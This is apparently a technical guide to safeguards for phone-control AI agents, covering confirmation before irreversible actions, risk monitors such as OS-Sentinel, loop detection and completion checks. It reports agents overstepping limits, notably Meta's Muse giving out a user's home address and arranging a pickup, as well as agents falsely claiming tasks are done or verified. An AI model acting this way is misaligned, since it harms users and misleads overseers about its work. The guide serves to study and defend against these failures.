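The host can sometimes make an action easier to reverse. If it took a screenshot of the open expense before the deletion, the user could retype the amount and date, although the screenshot would not bring back an attached receipt. The host could also have the agent archive a conversation or move a file to a "to delete" folder for the user to review. This doesn't suit every request, because someone who wants a private photo gone does not want it in another folder.

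### Recognise the action and choose a response

The host may receive only a pair of coordinates, so it first has to work out what the tap will do. The simplest method is to look up the element at those coordinates in the accessibility tree and read its label. The host can also search the screen for warnings such as "This cannot be undone", or use a model to assess the screenshot.

A check based on labels misses some risky actions. A bin icon may have no text description, and a swipe that deletes an email does not land on a button. Some agents can also bypass the screen. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agent can use device commands and other tools as well as taps, and should prefer them when they are more reliable. A command that deletes a file skips the app's "Are you sure?" dialog and usually its trash folder too. The host therefore has to check commands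 as well as taps.

Once the host has recognised the action, it can allow it, check it against the request, ask the user or refuse. The right response depends on whether the user asked for the action and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Move a requested photo to the trash folder | Yes, until the app empties the folder | Allow it and report it at the end |
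| Delete a requested expense in an app without a trash folder | No | Compare the open entry with the list of items to delete, and block the tap if it isn't there |
| Send a message containing the user's home address | No | Ask, showing the recipient and the full text |
| Pay for an order | Only if the seller gives a refund | Leave the final tap to the user |
| Clear an app's data when the request was to delete one recipe | No | Refuse |

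A user who asks the agent to delete two duplicate taxi expenses has already approved those deletions. If the host can confirm that the open page shows one of them, asking the user again adds little.

PhoneHarness's benchmark applies a similar scheme to whole tasks. Each safety task has one of three labels: the agent may do the task directly, must warn the user and get confirmation first, or must never do it automatically. The labels define the behavior the grader expects, but do not block anything during a run. The grader checks what the agent did, including whether it acted before getting confirmation or sent data to the wrong person. An agent that refuses and then changes the setting anyway fails the task.

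Li and colleagues tested four pairings of a planning model with a model that operates the screen, and the pairings refused between 80% and 90% of dangerous actions. The safety set has only 30 tasks, so if the rates cover all of them, the best and worst pairings differ by three tasks. The refusal rate does not measure how often the agents refused harmless requests. Li and colleagues describe the set as an early test rather than a safety certification.

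A single label for the whole task is too coarse for a live check. "Tidy up my photos" could involve both sorting pictures into albums, which is easy to reverse, and emptying the trash, which is not. The host has to judge each action separately.

### Coati's check before a form goes out

Coati, the phone agent that users install as an app, has such a check in its faster mode, where a lightweight model chooses most of the simple taps. Before one of these taps lands on a button, item or card labelled submit, save, send, export, confirm or pay, the host uses another fast model to check the screen once. This model checks whether every value the task requires is visible. If a value is missing or wrong, the host passes the step to a larger model with a description of the problem.

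In a test on a real phone, the agent had to order three copies of an item. It left the counter at two, filled in the rest of the form and chose "Submit order". The check returned "Copies is set to 2 instead of 3", the larger model tapped "+" once more, and the agent submitted the correct order. Without this check, only Coati's completion check could have caught the mistake, and only after the order had gone out.

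Ying and colleagues estimate that the check adds about one call to a fast model per task, because few taps submit or send anything. But the evidence for the check is a single success, and they did not compare runs with and without it. Coati's 86.5% success rate on AndroidWorld is not evidence for it either, because the larger model chose every action in that test.

A developer would have to change several things to use the same design for deletions. Ying and colleagues don't list "delete" among their labels. They add "and their equivalents", so the software may cover it, but the developer should test this with a real bin icon. The check also leaves out switches, although a switch in a messaging app may turn on automatic deletion of old messages.

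The question to the model would also have to change. It covers whether all the required values are on the screen, so an order with three copies and an unwanted extra item could pass. Before a deletion, the host should prompt the model to check whether the open entry is on the list of items to delete and whether anything else is selected.

Ying and colleagues also write that "a failed check never blocks the action". They seem to mean a check that produces no answer, for example because the model's server is down, since a negative answer does block the tap. Letting the tap through is reasonable when the agent is saving a note. Before a permanent deletion, the host should try the check again and then ask the user.

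A repeated action needs a check before it first runs. When Coati has to hide every sold listing in a marketplace app, the larger model plans the action, its scope and the stopping condition once. The host then taps "Hide" on each matching item without calling a model again. If the button were "Delete", a mistake in the scope could wrongly delete dozens of items within a minute or two, so the host should first compare the planned scope with the request.

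### OS-Sentinel's alarms

A list of labels covers only the risks that its developer thought of. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover more by combining fixed rules with a model's judgement. The rules check for changes to system files, sensitive words such as those for bank details, and patterns such as card numbers. Separately, a model examines the screenshots and the agent's actions. In the standard "strict" mode, OS-Sentinel raises an alarm if either check finds a problem.

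VeriSafe Agent, a 2025 system, instead uses logical rules to check each action before the phone carries it out. Sun and colleagues object that fixed rules are hard to extend to new situations and lack the context needed to distinguish harmless actions from real violations.

One of OS-Sentinel's ten risk categories, "Over-Automation", covers sensitive or high-stakes tasks that an agent automates without the user's awareness or approval. In one example, an agent with an "auto-clean" task closes system alerts that the user needs. This is close to overreach, but irreversible deletions have their own category, "Destructive Operations". Over-Automation makes up 18.6% of the unsafe test runs, the largest share, and Destructive Operations makes up 12.7%. Sun and colleagues chose the mix of runs, so these percentages do not measure how common the errors are in daily use.

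The test contains 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe. An agent based on GPT-4o attempted the tasks. Human annotators then completed or corrected its runs and marked the first unsafe step. Half of the safe runs are repaired versions of unsafe ones, so a detector cannot do well just by recognising a risky topic.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for each detector. Because half of the runs are unsafe, these two scores determine the share of unsafe runs the detector caught and the share of safe runs it flagged, which are shown in the last two columns.

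| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 60.8% | 56.0% | about 50% | about 28% |
| OS-Sentinel with GPT-4o | 60.8% | 66.1% | about 76% | about 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.2% | 57.1% | about 53% | about 33% |
| OS-Sentinel with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 73.0% | about 77% | about 33% |

With GPT-4o, the rules caught many more unsafe runs but nearly doubled the false alarms, so accuracy stayed the same. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they caught more unsafe runs with almost no extra false alarms. F1 alone doesn't show this difference. A detector that flagged every run would have an F1 of 66.7%, slightly better than OS-Sentinel with GPT-4o. Newer models may do better, since replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised OS-Sentinel's accuracy by about 10 points.

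To stop an action, though, the host has to judge single steps, and the results for that are much weaker. OS-Sentinel's best score was 31.4 out of 100. A detector earns full marks for leaving a safe run alone or raising an alarm at exactly the right step, and partial credit for an alarm one or two steps away. Under this formula, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50 on these 204 runs.

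Some of the alarms also come only after the action, when they can reveal a deletion but not prevent it. The prompt Sun and colleagues published for judging a step includes the screen that follows it, and the file rule compares the files before and after the action. To use OS-Sentinel as a check beforehand, a developer would have to do without the later screen and find a way to predict changes to files.

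Many of the false alarms involve changes the user requested. When the task was to clear an app's cache to free up space, the file rule flagged the change as destructive, while the annotators considered it safe. In bulk deletions of notifications, annotators often tolerated a few extra deletions if the notifications were only promotions, but the model tended to flag any bulk deletion the user had not confirmed. The stricter judgment is more defensible here, because an unrequested deletion is overreach even if the item was worthless.

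OS-Sentinel also has a "consensus" mode, which flags a run only when both the rules and the model find a problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this mode had an accuracy of 66.5% and an F1 of 52.8%, which implies that it caught about 37% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 4% of safe ones. A developer might accept that catch rate for deletions that go to a trash folder, but not for permanent ones.

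### What Google documents for Gemini

Most of Google's published safeguards for Gemini's app automation concern purchases and personal details. According to *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to and can reach only the apps the user has allowed. Google designed it to require the user's confirmation before making a purchase.

The feature's help page says Gemini may hand control to the user for passwords, payment details, sign-ins, new accounts and the final step of a transaction. For other sensitive steps, such as sending a message to a driver or changing a delivery address, it "aims to ask" for confirmation and then acts itself. A handover takes the user more effort, but it lets them see on the app's own page what the app is about to do before they make the final tap. A confirmation may show only the agent's description of the action.

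Neither document makes clear whether Gemini asks before it deletes something. The help page focuses on rides, food and groceries and gives its lists only as examples, so leaving out deletion doesn't mean that Gemini deletes things without asking. But someone who uses it in an app with notes or photos has no documented promise that it will ask first. The safest course is to test it on an item that doesn't matter.

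Google warns on its help page that, despite these safeguards, Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and that users are responsible for its actions. It also calls monitoring the most important protection. That advice is sound, but it fits poorly with a feature that works in the background so that users can do something else.

### The pickup that Muse arranged

An incident with another company's agent shows why it matters exactly what a user has approved. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to his account in Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer his home address and agreed to a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb said he didn't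 know any of this was happening.

Whether Muse exceeded its permissions is less clear. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that, according to Meta, Muse usually asks for permission. David Singleton of Meta said the company was investigating and that in similar reports it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026) points out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that those findings do not establish what happened in Robb's case, and Robb's screenshots do not prove that Muse ignored a permission.

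Muse runs on cloud computers, so the case is only indirect evidence about agents that tap through a phone's screen. It does show that an action can be irreversible without deleting anything, since a seller can't take back an address once a buyer has seen it. It also shows that a broad permission can cover more than the user had in mind. A seller who allows an agent to "reply to buyers" may be thinking of questions about the price, but the permission could also cover a message with a home address.

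A host could ask for confirmation before every message, but the seller would then have to approve each round of haggling. A better rule would be to let ordinary replies through and ask only when a message contains an address, a meeting time or an agreement to sell. Robb later gave Muse a similar rule, telling it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

### When users approve everything

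A confirmation helps only if the user reads it. Someone who has approved 20 correct deletions may approve the next one without looking at the amount. The host would then have a record of the user's consent, but the wrong expense would still be deleted. If Meta is right that Muse usually asks correctly, some users who complained may have approved more than they realised.

The tests of Coati, PhoneHarness and OS-Sentinel did not measure how often people reject a wrong action when asked to confirm it. The closest evidence is that Rosset and colleagues' reviewers missed errors in recorded web-agent runs even though they had time to study each one. A user who glances at a notification will probably miss more, although the two situations differ.

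False alarms add to the problem. If 50 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, OS-Sentinel with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag about 38 unsafe runs and 314 safe ones at the rates in the table, so roughly eight of every nine alarms would be false. Everyday tasks may cause fewer false alarms than the test runs, since many of the safe test runs resemble unsafe ones, but users would still see far more false alarms than correct ones.

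Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that the host should let most actions through and ask the user only about the ones it flags. Whether this protects users better than asking every time depends on how attentive they remain. If the host flags 77% of unsafe runs and users catch 90% of the mistakes in those runs, together they stop 0.77 × 0.9, or about 69%. Asking about every action would do better only if users still caught more than 69% of mistakes despite the extra dialogs.

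A team can test whether its own users catch mistakes before they approve an action. It can add deliberate mistakes to a test session, such as a dialog that names the $24.00 ride instead of a duplicate, and count how many the users approve. Repeating the test after a week of normal use would show whether their attention fades.

The host can also ask less often without giving up protection. It can block any deletion that isn't on the list, use the trash folder where there is one, and combine the remaining permanent deletions into one question. For the taxi request, a useful dialog would read, "Permanently delete 2 of the 3 expenses marked Taxi, $18.50, 3 March? One will remain." The user can notice a mistake from these details, but not from "Allow the agent to continue?"

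The host should take those details from the app's screen, not from the model's description. An agent that has confused two entries may describe the $18.50 ride while the $24.00 one is open, and if the user approved, it would delete a ride the user had not agreed to delete. The approval should cover only the entries named in the dialog, so the host must compare each page the agent opens with the approved details before letting the agent tap the bin.

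## Catch repeated screens and actions that have no effect

After a tap reaches the phone, the host can check whether it did anything. A repeated-screen check triggers when the screen, or the screen and the action together, stays the same or recurs. It can stop an agent from using its whole step budget on a button that does nothing. However, a rule that triggers too easily ends runs that are going well, and an agent that responds to an unchanged screen by tapping again may delete a second item.

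### What an unchanged screen can mean

| Cause | Clue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The tap missed, or the app ignored it | The target is still there and enabled after a wait | Locate the target again and press it another way |
| The page is still loading | A spinner, a blank area, or two captures that differ | Wait and look again without tapping |
| The list has ended | A scroll leaves the same last row in place | Scroll once more from another starting point, then treat the list as fully read |
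| The button is disabled | It is grey, or the interface tree marks it as disabled | Look for an empty required field |
| The change is tiny or invisible | A counter, a switch or a setting the page doesn't show | Compare the text next to the target, or open the page that shows the result |

*A3* (2025), a benchmark of phone agents in everyday apps, reports that taps at the wrong coordinates are among the most common errors. These taps either do nothing or open the wrong page. Accurate taps can fail too. Ying and colleagues found that some lists ignore taps sent through Android's accessibility service, and that one app ignored presses of 50 milliseconds or longer just after it launched. When a list item doesn't respond, Coati's host triggers the item's own click function instead of tapping its position.

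The host should report an ineffective action the first time it happens, because a rule that looks only for identical actions in a row can miss it. In a run from *AndroidLong*, a benchmark of long, repetitive phone tasks, the agent typed text at least three times when no text box was active, with other actions in between. It carried on as if the text had gone in and completed none of the task's eight parts.

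Waiting helps an agent tell a slow page from a broken one. *GUITester* (2026), which tests whether agents can find faults in apps, describes two phone agents that kept tapping unresponsive elements until a rule ended the run. The agents could not tell whether an action was slow to take effect or had failed.

Some actions work without changing the screen. The prompt in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of choosing a colour before drawing, and lets the model assume that such a click succeeded. That assumption is reasonable for a colour, but after a deletion or a payment the agent should open the page that shows the result.

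### Compare the screens

The host can compare pixels, text or the interface tree, and in Coati's fast mode it uses all three. It divides the screenshots from before and after the action into a grid, compares the brightness of each cell and notes where the changed cells are relative to the target. It also compares the text of the elements and reads the target's state, such as whether a switch has turned on. It reports "no change" only if no cell changed. Any change on or beside the target counts as evidence that the action worked, even if only the number next to a plus button changed.

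Each kind of comparison has a weakness:

- **Pixels** change when the clock advances or an advertisement moves, even if the tap did nothing. The host should ignore the status bar and treat a change far from the target as uncertain, because it could be an animation or a genuine "Saved" message.
- **Text** misses changes without words, such as a selected colour.
- **The interface tree** gives exact states, but an app that draws its own screen may supply little or none of it. Coati's own progress display also interfered. While it could receive touches, the tree contained only 2 of the app's 63 elements, and two trees that incomplete could match even if the app had changed.

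If the comparisons disagree, the host should record the result as unknown. Coati then looks again without assuming success.

### Count repeated failures

A model may tap the same button again a few pixels away, so a check that requires identical coordinates can miss repeated actions. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a loop check for desktop agents that run on small local models. Two clicks match if they are of the same type and their targets lie within 80 pixels of each other. Typed text and key presses must match exactly, while scrolls and waits match by type alone. On a phone, 80 pixels may cover two small buttons, so it is safer to identify the element from the interface tree. Coati does this where it can, and otherwise uses a grid cell sized at 4% of the screen.

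Coati's stopping rule counts how many times in a row the agent has tried the same type of action on the same target and the same screen, and failed. In symbols, the count at step t is

N(t) = max{n : φ(a(t−k)) = φ(a(t)), σ(o(t−k)) = σ(o(t)) and v(t−k) ∈ {failed, drifted}, for every k from 0 to n−1}.

Here a is an action and φ(a) is its type and target. The screen is o, and σ(o) is a signature the host uses to recognise it. The verdict on the action is v, where "drifted" means that the agent has ended up somewhere that doesn't fit the task. Waits and screenshots don't change the count N, and any successful action resets it to zero. If the agent taps a button without effect, waits, and taps it again without effect, N is 2. If it then fills in a missing field, N returns to zero.

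An attempt with the verdict "unknown" interrupts the formula's count, so an agent may carry on for a long time if the host can't read its results. The formula also misses the agent that kept switching Bluetooth on and off, because every tap worked. To catch such cycles, the host has to remember earlier screens or actions. Lee and Choi's check looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions.

### Set the limit according to the response

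The published rules differ both in how many repeats they allow and in what happens next.

| System | What counts as a repeat | Limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | The same action in a row | 10 | The run ends |
| Coati | The same type of action fails on the same target and screen | Not published | The run ends |
| VLAA-GUI | The same action on the same target has no visible effect | 2 | The agent must use another way of interacting |
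| VLAA-GUI | The same screen appears in a row | 3 | The agent must change its strategy |
| CANDID | A similar action within the last few steps, or a cycle | 3 for a similar action | A model confirms the loop, then the host looks for an alternative |

The limit on repeats can be low if reaching it only makes the agent look again, but it should be higher if reaching it ends the run. Lee and Choi tested several limits with the model Qwen3-VL-8B. It succeeded on 32.8% of desktop tasks without their check, 33.0% with a limit of two, and about 35% with a limit of three, four or five. They suggest a limit of two interrupted legitimate repetition.

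*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent of the same name, tested on Linux and Windows, that has a three-tier check called the Loop Breaker. The first two tiers are the rules in the table. If an action has no visible effect, the agent should wait and look again. If the action fails again, the agent must switch methods, for instance from a keyboard shortcut to a menu. After three identical screens in a row, it must make a broader change, such as editing the file with code. Neither tier catches an agent that alternates between two screens, so in the third tier a separate model call reviews the recent steps after every action and can ban the repeated action from the next step.

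Han and colleagues compared success rates with and without the Loop Breaker on 361 Linux tasks:

| Model | Step budget | Without | With | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 62.70% | 64.13% | +1.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 69.67% | 71.11% | +1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.63% | 71.67% | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 49.30% | 43.15% | −6.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 58.90% | 63.14% | +4.24 |
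| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 66.95% | 68.77% | +1.82 |

Han and colleagues attribute the loss at 15 steps to recovery, because each change of approach uses up actions. This matters for phones too, because AndroidWorld's step limits for simple tasks are similarly tight. But none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. If the runs with and without the check were independent samples, a difference on 361 tasks would have to exceed about seven points to do so. Both versions ran the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The uncertainty is greater on the 154 Windows tasks, where the check added 7.8 points at 50 steps and 5.2 at 100.

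The drop in looping is more direct evidence. With a budget of 100 steps, the share of steps wasted in loops fell from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 3.2% to 2.1% for Sonnet. Han and colleagues did not test other limits.

A phone agent should not copy the Loop Breaker's alternatives without further checks. If a delete button doesn't respond, the agent might switch to a command that deletes the file directly, and the host has to check that command too.

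### The greyed-out Post button

Wu and colleagues recorded a case on a real phone in which retrying could never work. The task was to publish a post in a Reddit community that requires a label, called a flair. The Post button stays grey until the user chooses one.

The base model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, filled in the title and text and tapped the grey Post button at step 10. It then tapped Post at every remaining step until it reached its 60-step limit, repeating its reasoning word for word. A version trained further in the simulator also tapped the grey button, at steps 13 and 14. At step 15 it detected the button's colour and an asterisk on "Add tags & flair" that marked a required field. It opened the menu, chose "Tech" and applied it. The Post button turned blue, the tap at step 18 worked, and the run finished in 22 steps.

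MobileGym's rule that stops a run after ten identical actions was active in the simulator but not on the phone. It would have ended the base model's run at step 19, saving 41 steps but leaving the post unpublished. When the base model failed at tasks that change something, paired runs averaged 16.7 steps in the simulator and 38.3 on the phone. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to the rule.

The successful run also shows how a stricter check could do harm. Ending the run after two failed taps would have stopped the model one step before it found the cause. A permanent ban on tapping Post would have blocked the tap that finally worked, so any ban should expire when the screen or the button's state changes. If the interface tree shows that the button is disabled, the host could also tell the model this after the first failed tap. Each model was run only once, so the runs illustrate the mechanism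 but don't show how often training fixes it.

### When the check stops a good run

An earlier version of Coati succeeded on 72.4% of AndroidWorld's tasks. In 14 of its 32 failures, it stopped while it still had steps left. In another ten, it ran out of steps after a newly launched app appeared as a blank screen, and in two it left a slider short of its maximum. Ying and colleagues introduced the stopping rule for repeated failures on the same target, made the host wait for a launched app to appear, and set sliders directly to their extremes. Together, these changes recovered nine of the failed tasks without losing any of ten tasks the agent had already solved. Ying and colleagues don't report how many of the nine came from the new stopping rule.

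A rule that ended the run after any three failures would stop an agent that missed the search box, opened the wrong menu and then tapped a pop-up too early. These mistakes are all different, and the agent may be about to recover. Three failures with the same button on the same screen are much better evidence that it is stuck.

Many tasks also require repeating the same action. Backspace removes one character at a time, and a plus button may need 12 taps to reach the right number. MobileGym's rule, which counts identical actions whatever their effect, would end that run at the tenth tap. An agent that clears a list from the top may tap the same spot for every item. In one of Coati's test tasks, the agent has to refresh a marketplace until the price of a listing drops on the fifth refresh, so the first four taps are necessary even though the price stays the same.

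The host should therefore measure progress in terms of the task, such as the length of the text when the agent presses backspace, the number beside a plus button when it taps the button, or the number of items left when it deletes. Any quantity in the request also sets an upper limit. An agent raising a counter from one to three needs two successful taps, so the host can block a third. If the request gives no quantity, the host can allow a fixed number of attempts without progress. Coati ends a planned loop after eight actions without handling an item.

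### Why a second tap can delete a second item

Retrying at the same position is especially risky in a list that moves up after each deletion. In the example below, every row in the app has a bin icon, and the user wants one of two identical $18.50 taxi expenses deleted.

| Moment | Expenses stored in the app | Expenses in the latest screenshot | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.50, $18.50, $24.00, lunch | $18.50, $18.50, $24.00, lunch | Tap the bin in row 2 |
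| 2 | $18.50, $24.00, lunch | $18.50, $18.50, $24.00, lunch | Tap the bin in row 2 again |
| 3 | $18.50, lunch | $18.50, lunch | None yet |

The host took the second screenshot before the app had redrawn the list, so the agent thought its first tap had failed, and it deleted the $24.00 ride.

None of the limits in the earlier table would prevent this, because the first repeat already does the damage. The closest recorded case is the replayed delete sequence that Gu and colleagues found, but those agents had planned the repetition and weren't retrying a tap that seemed to have failed.

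For deletions, the host should allow no blind retries and follow a stricter procedure:

1. Before the tap, record the item's details and the number of items in the list.
2. After the tap, wait until two captures in a row match, then read the list again.
3. If the number has fallen by one, count the deletion as done.
4. If the number is the same, leave the list and reopen it, in case the app is showing old data.
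5. If the item is still there, find it by its details and treat the next tap as a new deletion, with all the usual checks.

If a long list contains many copies of the same expense, deleting one may leave the visible part of the screen unchanged. To confirm the deletion, the agent has to scroll to the end and count the entries, or use a total that the app displays.

### Get the agent out of the loop

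Telling the model that it is stuck may not be enough. When Lee and Choi gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B a written warning about a loop, it repeated the exact same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of cases ended in failure. Larger models may respond better. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) describes a more specific routine for phone agents. The model predicts the effect of each action, and if the screen stays the same, it must identify why the action failed and find the correct target before it acts again.

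Once the model confirms that it is stuck, CANDID's host has it propose four possible next actions and removes those that match the loop. If several remain, the model picks one. The four proposals were all different in 47.7% of cases and all the same in 8.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B used only this part of CANDID, and its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8%, averaged over five runs of each version. The gain is small but probably real. On a phone, each alternative still has to pass the checks for scope and irreversible actions, because the model may propose "Clear all" when a "Delete" button doesn't work.

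CANDID's host also removes any declaration of success from the proposals. Lee and Choi had reason to do this, because loop recovery alone reduced repetition in the larger Qwen model but turned some of those failures into false completions. On a phone, the same ban could keep an agent running even longer after it has finished its task. An agent that has already switched Bluetooth on and keeps tapping the switch needs to declare success, and a host that requires a different action may lead it to change something else. It is safer to let the agent declare success and then check whether the declaration is true.

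## Check that the task is done before the run ends

A completion check is a test that an agent's claim to be finished must pass before the run ends as a success. The host should run the check, because an agent that misjudges its own work will usually misreport it too.

### Why the agent's word is weak evidence

Phone agents often report success when they have failed, as the MobileGym results showed. Newer models still do this in other settings. In the robot-control tests of *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 34.2%.

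An agent often has evidence that the task isn't done but doesn't use it. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on robots. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. When a fresh model judged the final images that the agents had already received, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again.

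Checking each action separately does not solve this. When the robot's interface reported failed actions, the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. It also does not help much if the agent writes that it has verified everything. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes three command-line runs in which the agent noticed a discrepancy, blamed it on something else, such as its own test set-up, and still reported every requirement as verified. In all three, the grader failed the item the agent had dismissed.

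### What a completion check needs

A completion check needs the request written as a list of testable conditions, evidence for each condition, a verdict, and a rule for missing evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with all four. The verifier examines a run after the agent has stopped, mainly for scoring and training, but a host could use the same structure before it accepts the agent's claim that the task is done.

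The verifier first explores the app and writes the conditions for completing the task. Each mandatory condition must come from the request. If the user wants a note saved, the conditions are that the note has the requested text and that it was saved. The folder where the app keeps its notes is only a place to look. The verifier then marks each condition as met, unmet or unknown. A screenshot taken after the action, a file or a database entry can show that a condition is met. The verifier can use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but the message alone isn't enough evidence to mark a condition as met or unmet. If no condition is unmet but a mandatory one is still unknown, the verifier can decline to give a verdict.

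For the request to delete two of three identical taxi expenses, the conditions could look like this:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Exactly one "Taxi, $18.50, 3 March" entry remains | The expense list, read to the end after the last deletion |
| If only one copy had a receipt, that copy remains | The open entry, compared with the notes from before the deletion |
| The app has saved the change | The same list after the agent leaves and reopens it |
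| Every other expense is still there | The list from before the run, compared with the list afterwards |

The message "Expense deleted" doesn't show that any of these conditions is met. The third condition guards against a common oversight. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports several runs in which screen-operating agents declared success without confirming that the app had saved or exported their work.

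On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues compared their verifier with a model that judged each run in a single call. The single-call judge passed 15.4% of the failed runs, and the verifier passed 7.7%. The verifier reached a verdict in 82% of runs and was right in 95.1% of those, so its reliability comes partly from giving no verdict on the hard cases. It could also read files and databases that an ordinary phone app cannot open.

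Completion is harder to check through the screen alone. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system with the same name, in which a judge decides what to check and a second agent looks for the evidence in the app. On 100 runs from MobileWorld, the verdict matched the true outcome 64.0% of the time with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 74.0% with Kimi-K2.6, and 77.5% with a small model trained for the job. Developers can therefore expect a completion check to accept some unfinished work and reject some finished work.

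### How Coati checks a claim

Coati's check is part of VerifyLoop, which also checks individual actions. When the agent claims to be finished, the host gives a fast model three kinds of evidence:

- the current screen
- the last result screen of every other app the task used
- the record of any repeated steps that the host carried out by itself

The model compares this evidence with the values in the request. The screens from other apps can matter here. For example, if the user wants an amount copied from a message into the expense app, the final screen shows what the agent entered, but only the message shows whether it was the right amount. If the user asked a question, the model also reads the answer from the final screen.

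If the check accepts the claim, the run ends as a success. If it rejects the claim, the agent returns to work and the larger model receives the reason. If the check is unavailable, the run ends as "unverified". An earlier version lacked this rule, and when two of 116 checks timed out, the host reported both tasks as done.

### How much Coati's check helps

Ying and colleagues ran AndroidWorld's 116 tasks once without VerifyLoop and three times with it. Without VerifyLoop, 9 of 112 declared completions (8.0%) were false, compared with 16 of 299 accepted completions (5.4%) with it. They describe this as a reduction of about a third.

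These counts are too small to rule out chance. Across both versions, 25 of 411 completions were false, or 6.1%, so a standard test gives

z = (0.080 − 0.054) / √(0.061 × 0.939 × (1/112 + 1/299)) ≈ 1.0.

If the check had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about one comparison in three. The 95% interval runs from about 3 percentage points worse to 8 points better. A team would need roughly 1,400 declared completions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

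Over the three trials, the check rejected 61 claims that a task was complete. The agent then solved 40 of those tasks, and the other 21 runs ended as reported failures. Some of the 40 may already have been complete when the check rejected them, so it may not have helped in every case. Without VerifyLoop, the agent made nine false claims in one trial. With it, the host rejected about 20 claims per trial and still accepted about five false ones. If the agent made false claims equally often in both versions, most of the rejected claims must have been correct. But the rates may have differed, because turning VerifyLoop off also removed the checks on individual actions.

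The success rates show the same pattern. With VerifyLoop, about 301 of the 348 runs left the phone in the right state, but only 283 ended with an accepted and correct declaration. So in roughly 18 runs Coati did the task without confirming it to the user, compared with about one run in the trial without VerifyLoop. When a claim is wrongly rejected, the user may only need to check the phone briefly, whereas a false "done" can go unnoticed for weeks.

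The compared agents all used Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Agent | Trials | Success rate | False share of declared completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coati with VerifyLoop | 3 | 86.5% | 5.4% |
| Coati without VerifyLoop | 1 | 89.7% | 8.0% |
| Artemis, screen access only | 3 | 77.6% | not reported |
| FinalRun | 1 | 59.9% | 14.5% |
| Midscene | 1 | 59.1% | 7.5% |

Midscene's declarations that a task was done were about as reliable as those of Coati without VerifyLoop, although Midscene solved far fewer tasks. The rival agents failed mostly because they ran out of steps, and an agent whose run is cut off by the host never declares the task done, rightly or wrongly. The last column therefore shows how far a user can trust an agent's declaration, but not how often an agent fails to finish.

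### When the final screen is not enough

Ying and colleagues built a test app called Car Market with 40 listings, six with a "Sold" badge. The task was to "hide every listing marked Sold". In an early run, Coati hid one of the six and claimed to be finished. The other five were further down the list, off screen. The check used only the final screen, detected no problem and accepted the claim.

In another run that involved six items, the agent did everything correctly, but the check rejected its claim that the task was done three times because no single screen showed all six. When the final screen doesn't show all the work, a check that uses only that screen must either accept the rest without evidence or reject correct work.

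Coati's record of repeated steps solves both problems when the host carries out the repetition. For each loop, the host records the action, the items it handled, why it stopped and whether it reached the end of the list. The host adds an item only after it detects that the target has changed. If a task covers every matching item, a loop that stopped before the end of the list fails the check. With this record, Coati hid all six listings in each of five runs.

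For deletions, the record should also contain each item's details, because a changed target doesn't show that the item belonged on the list.

Other failures leave no trace on the final screen:

- **Taking a photo:** The shutter ignored Coati's taps in two trials, but the viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. The check should look for a new picture in the gallery.
- **Finding the time of a meeting:** Coati found the right event but ended on a page that showed the date and hid the time. It twice reported the wrong hour.
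- **Setting the brightness to maximum:** The slider looked full, but the stored value was slightly too low. The benchmark may be too strict here. Zhang (2026), in *ScopeAct*, points out that AndroidWorld requires a value of 255, while the phone's settings display 100% for anything from 249 upwards.

For each condition, the developer should therefore choose evidence that would look different if the task had failed.

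### VLAA-GUI's strict judge

VLAA-GUI, the desktop agent with the Loop Breaker, checks completion in two stages. At the start, the agent writes one to three conditions that it can test on the screen, and it updates their status at every step. When it considers all of them met, a separate model call checks the original request for any requirement the agent left off its list. Han and colleagues introduced this process as the Completeness Verifier in April 2026 and have since renamed it the Completeness-Aware Planner.

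The second model must find direct visual evidence for everything, including confirmation that a file was saved or a message was sent. If the request gives an exact value, that value must be readable on the screen or in the record of the run. The software turns an acceptance into a rejection if the model also lists missing steps or uses phrases such as "not sure".

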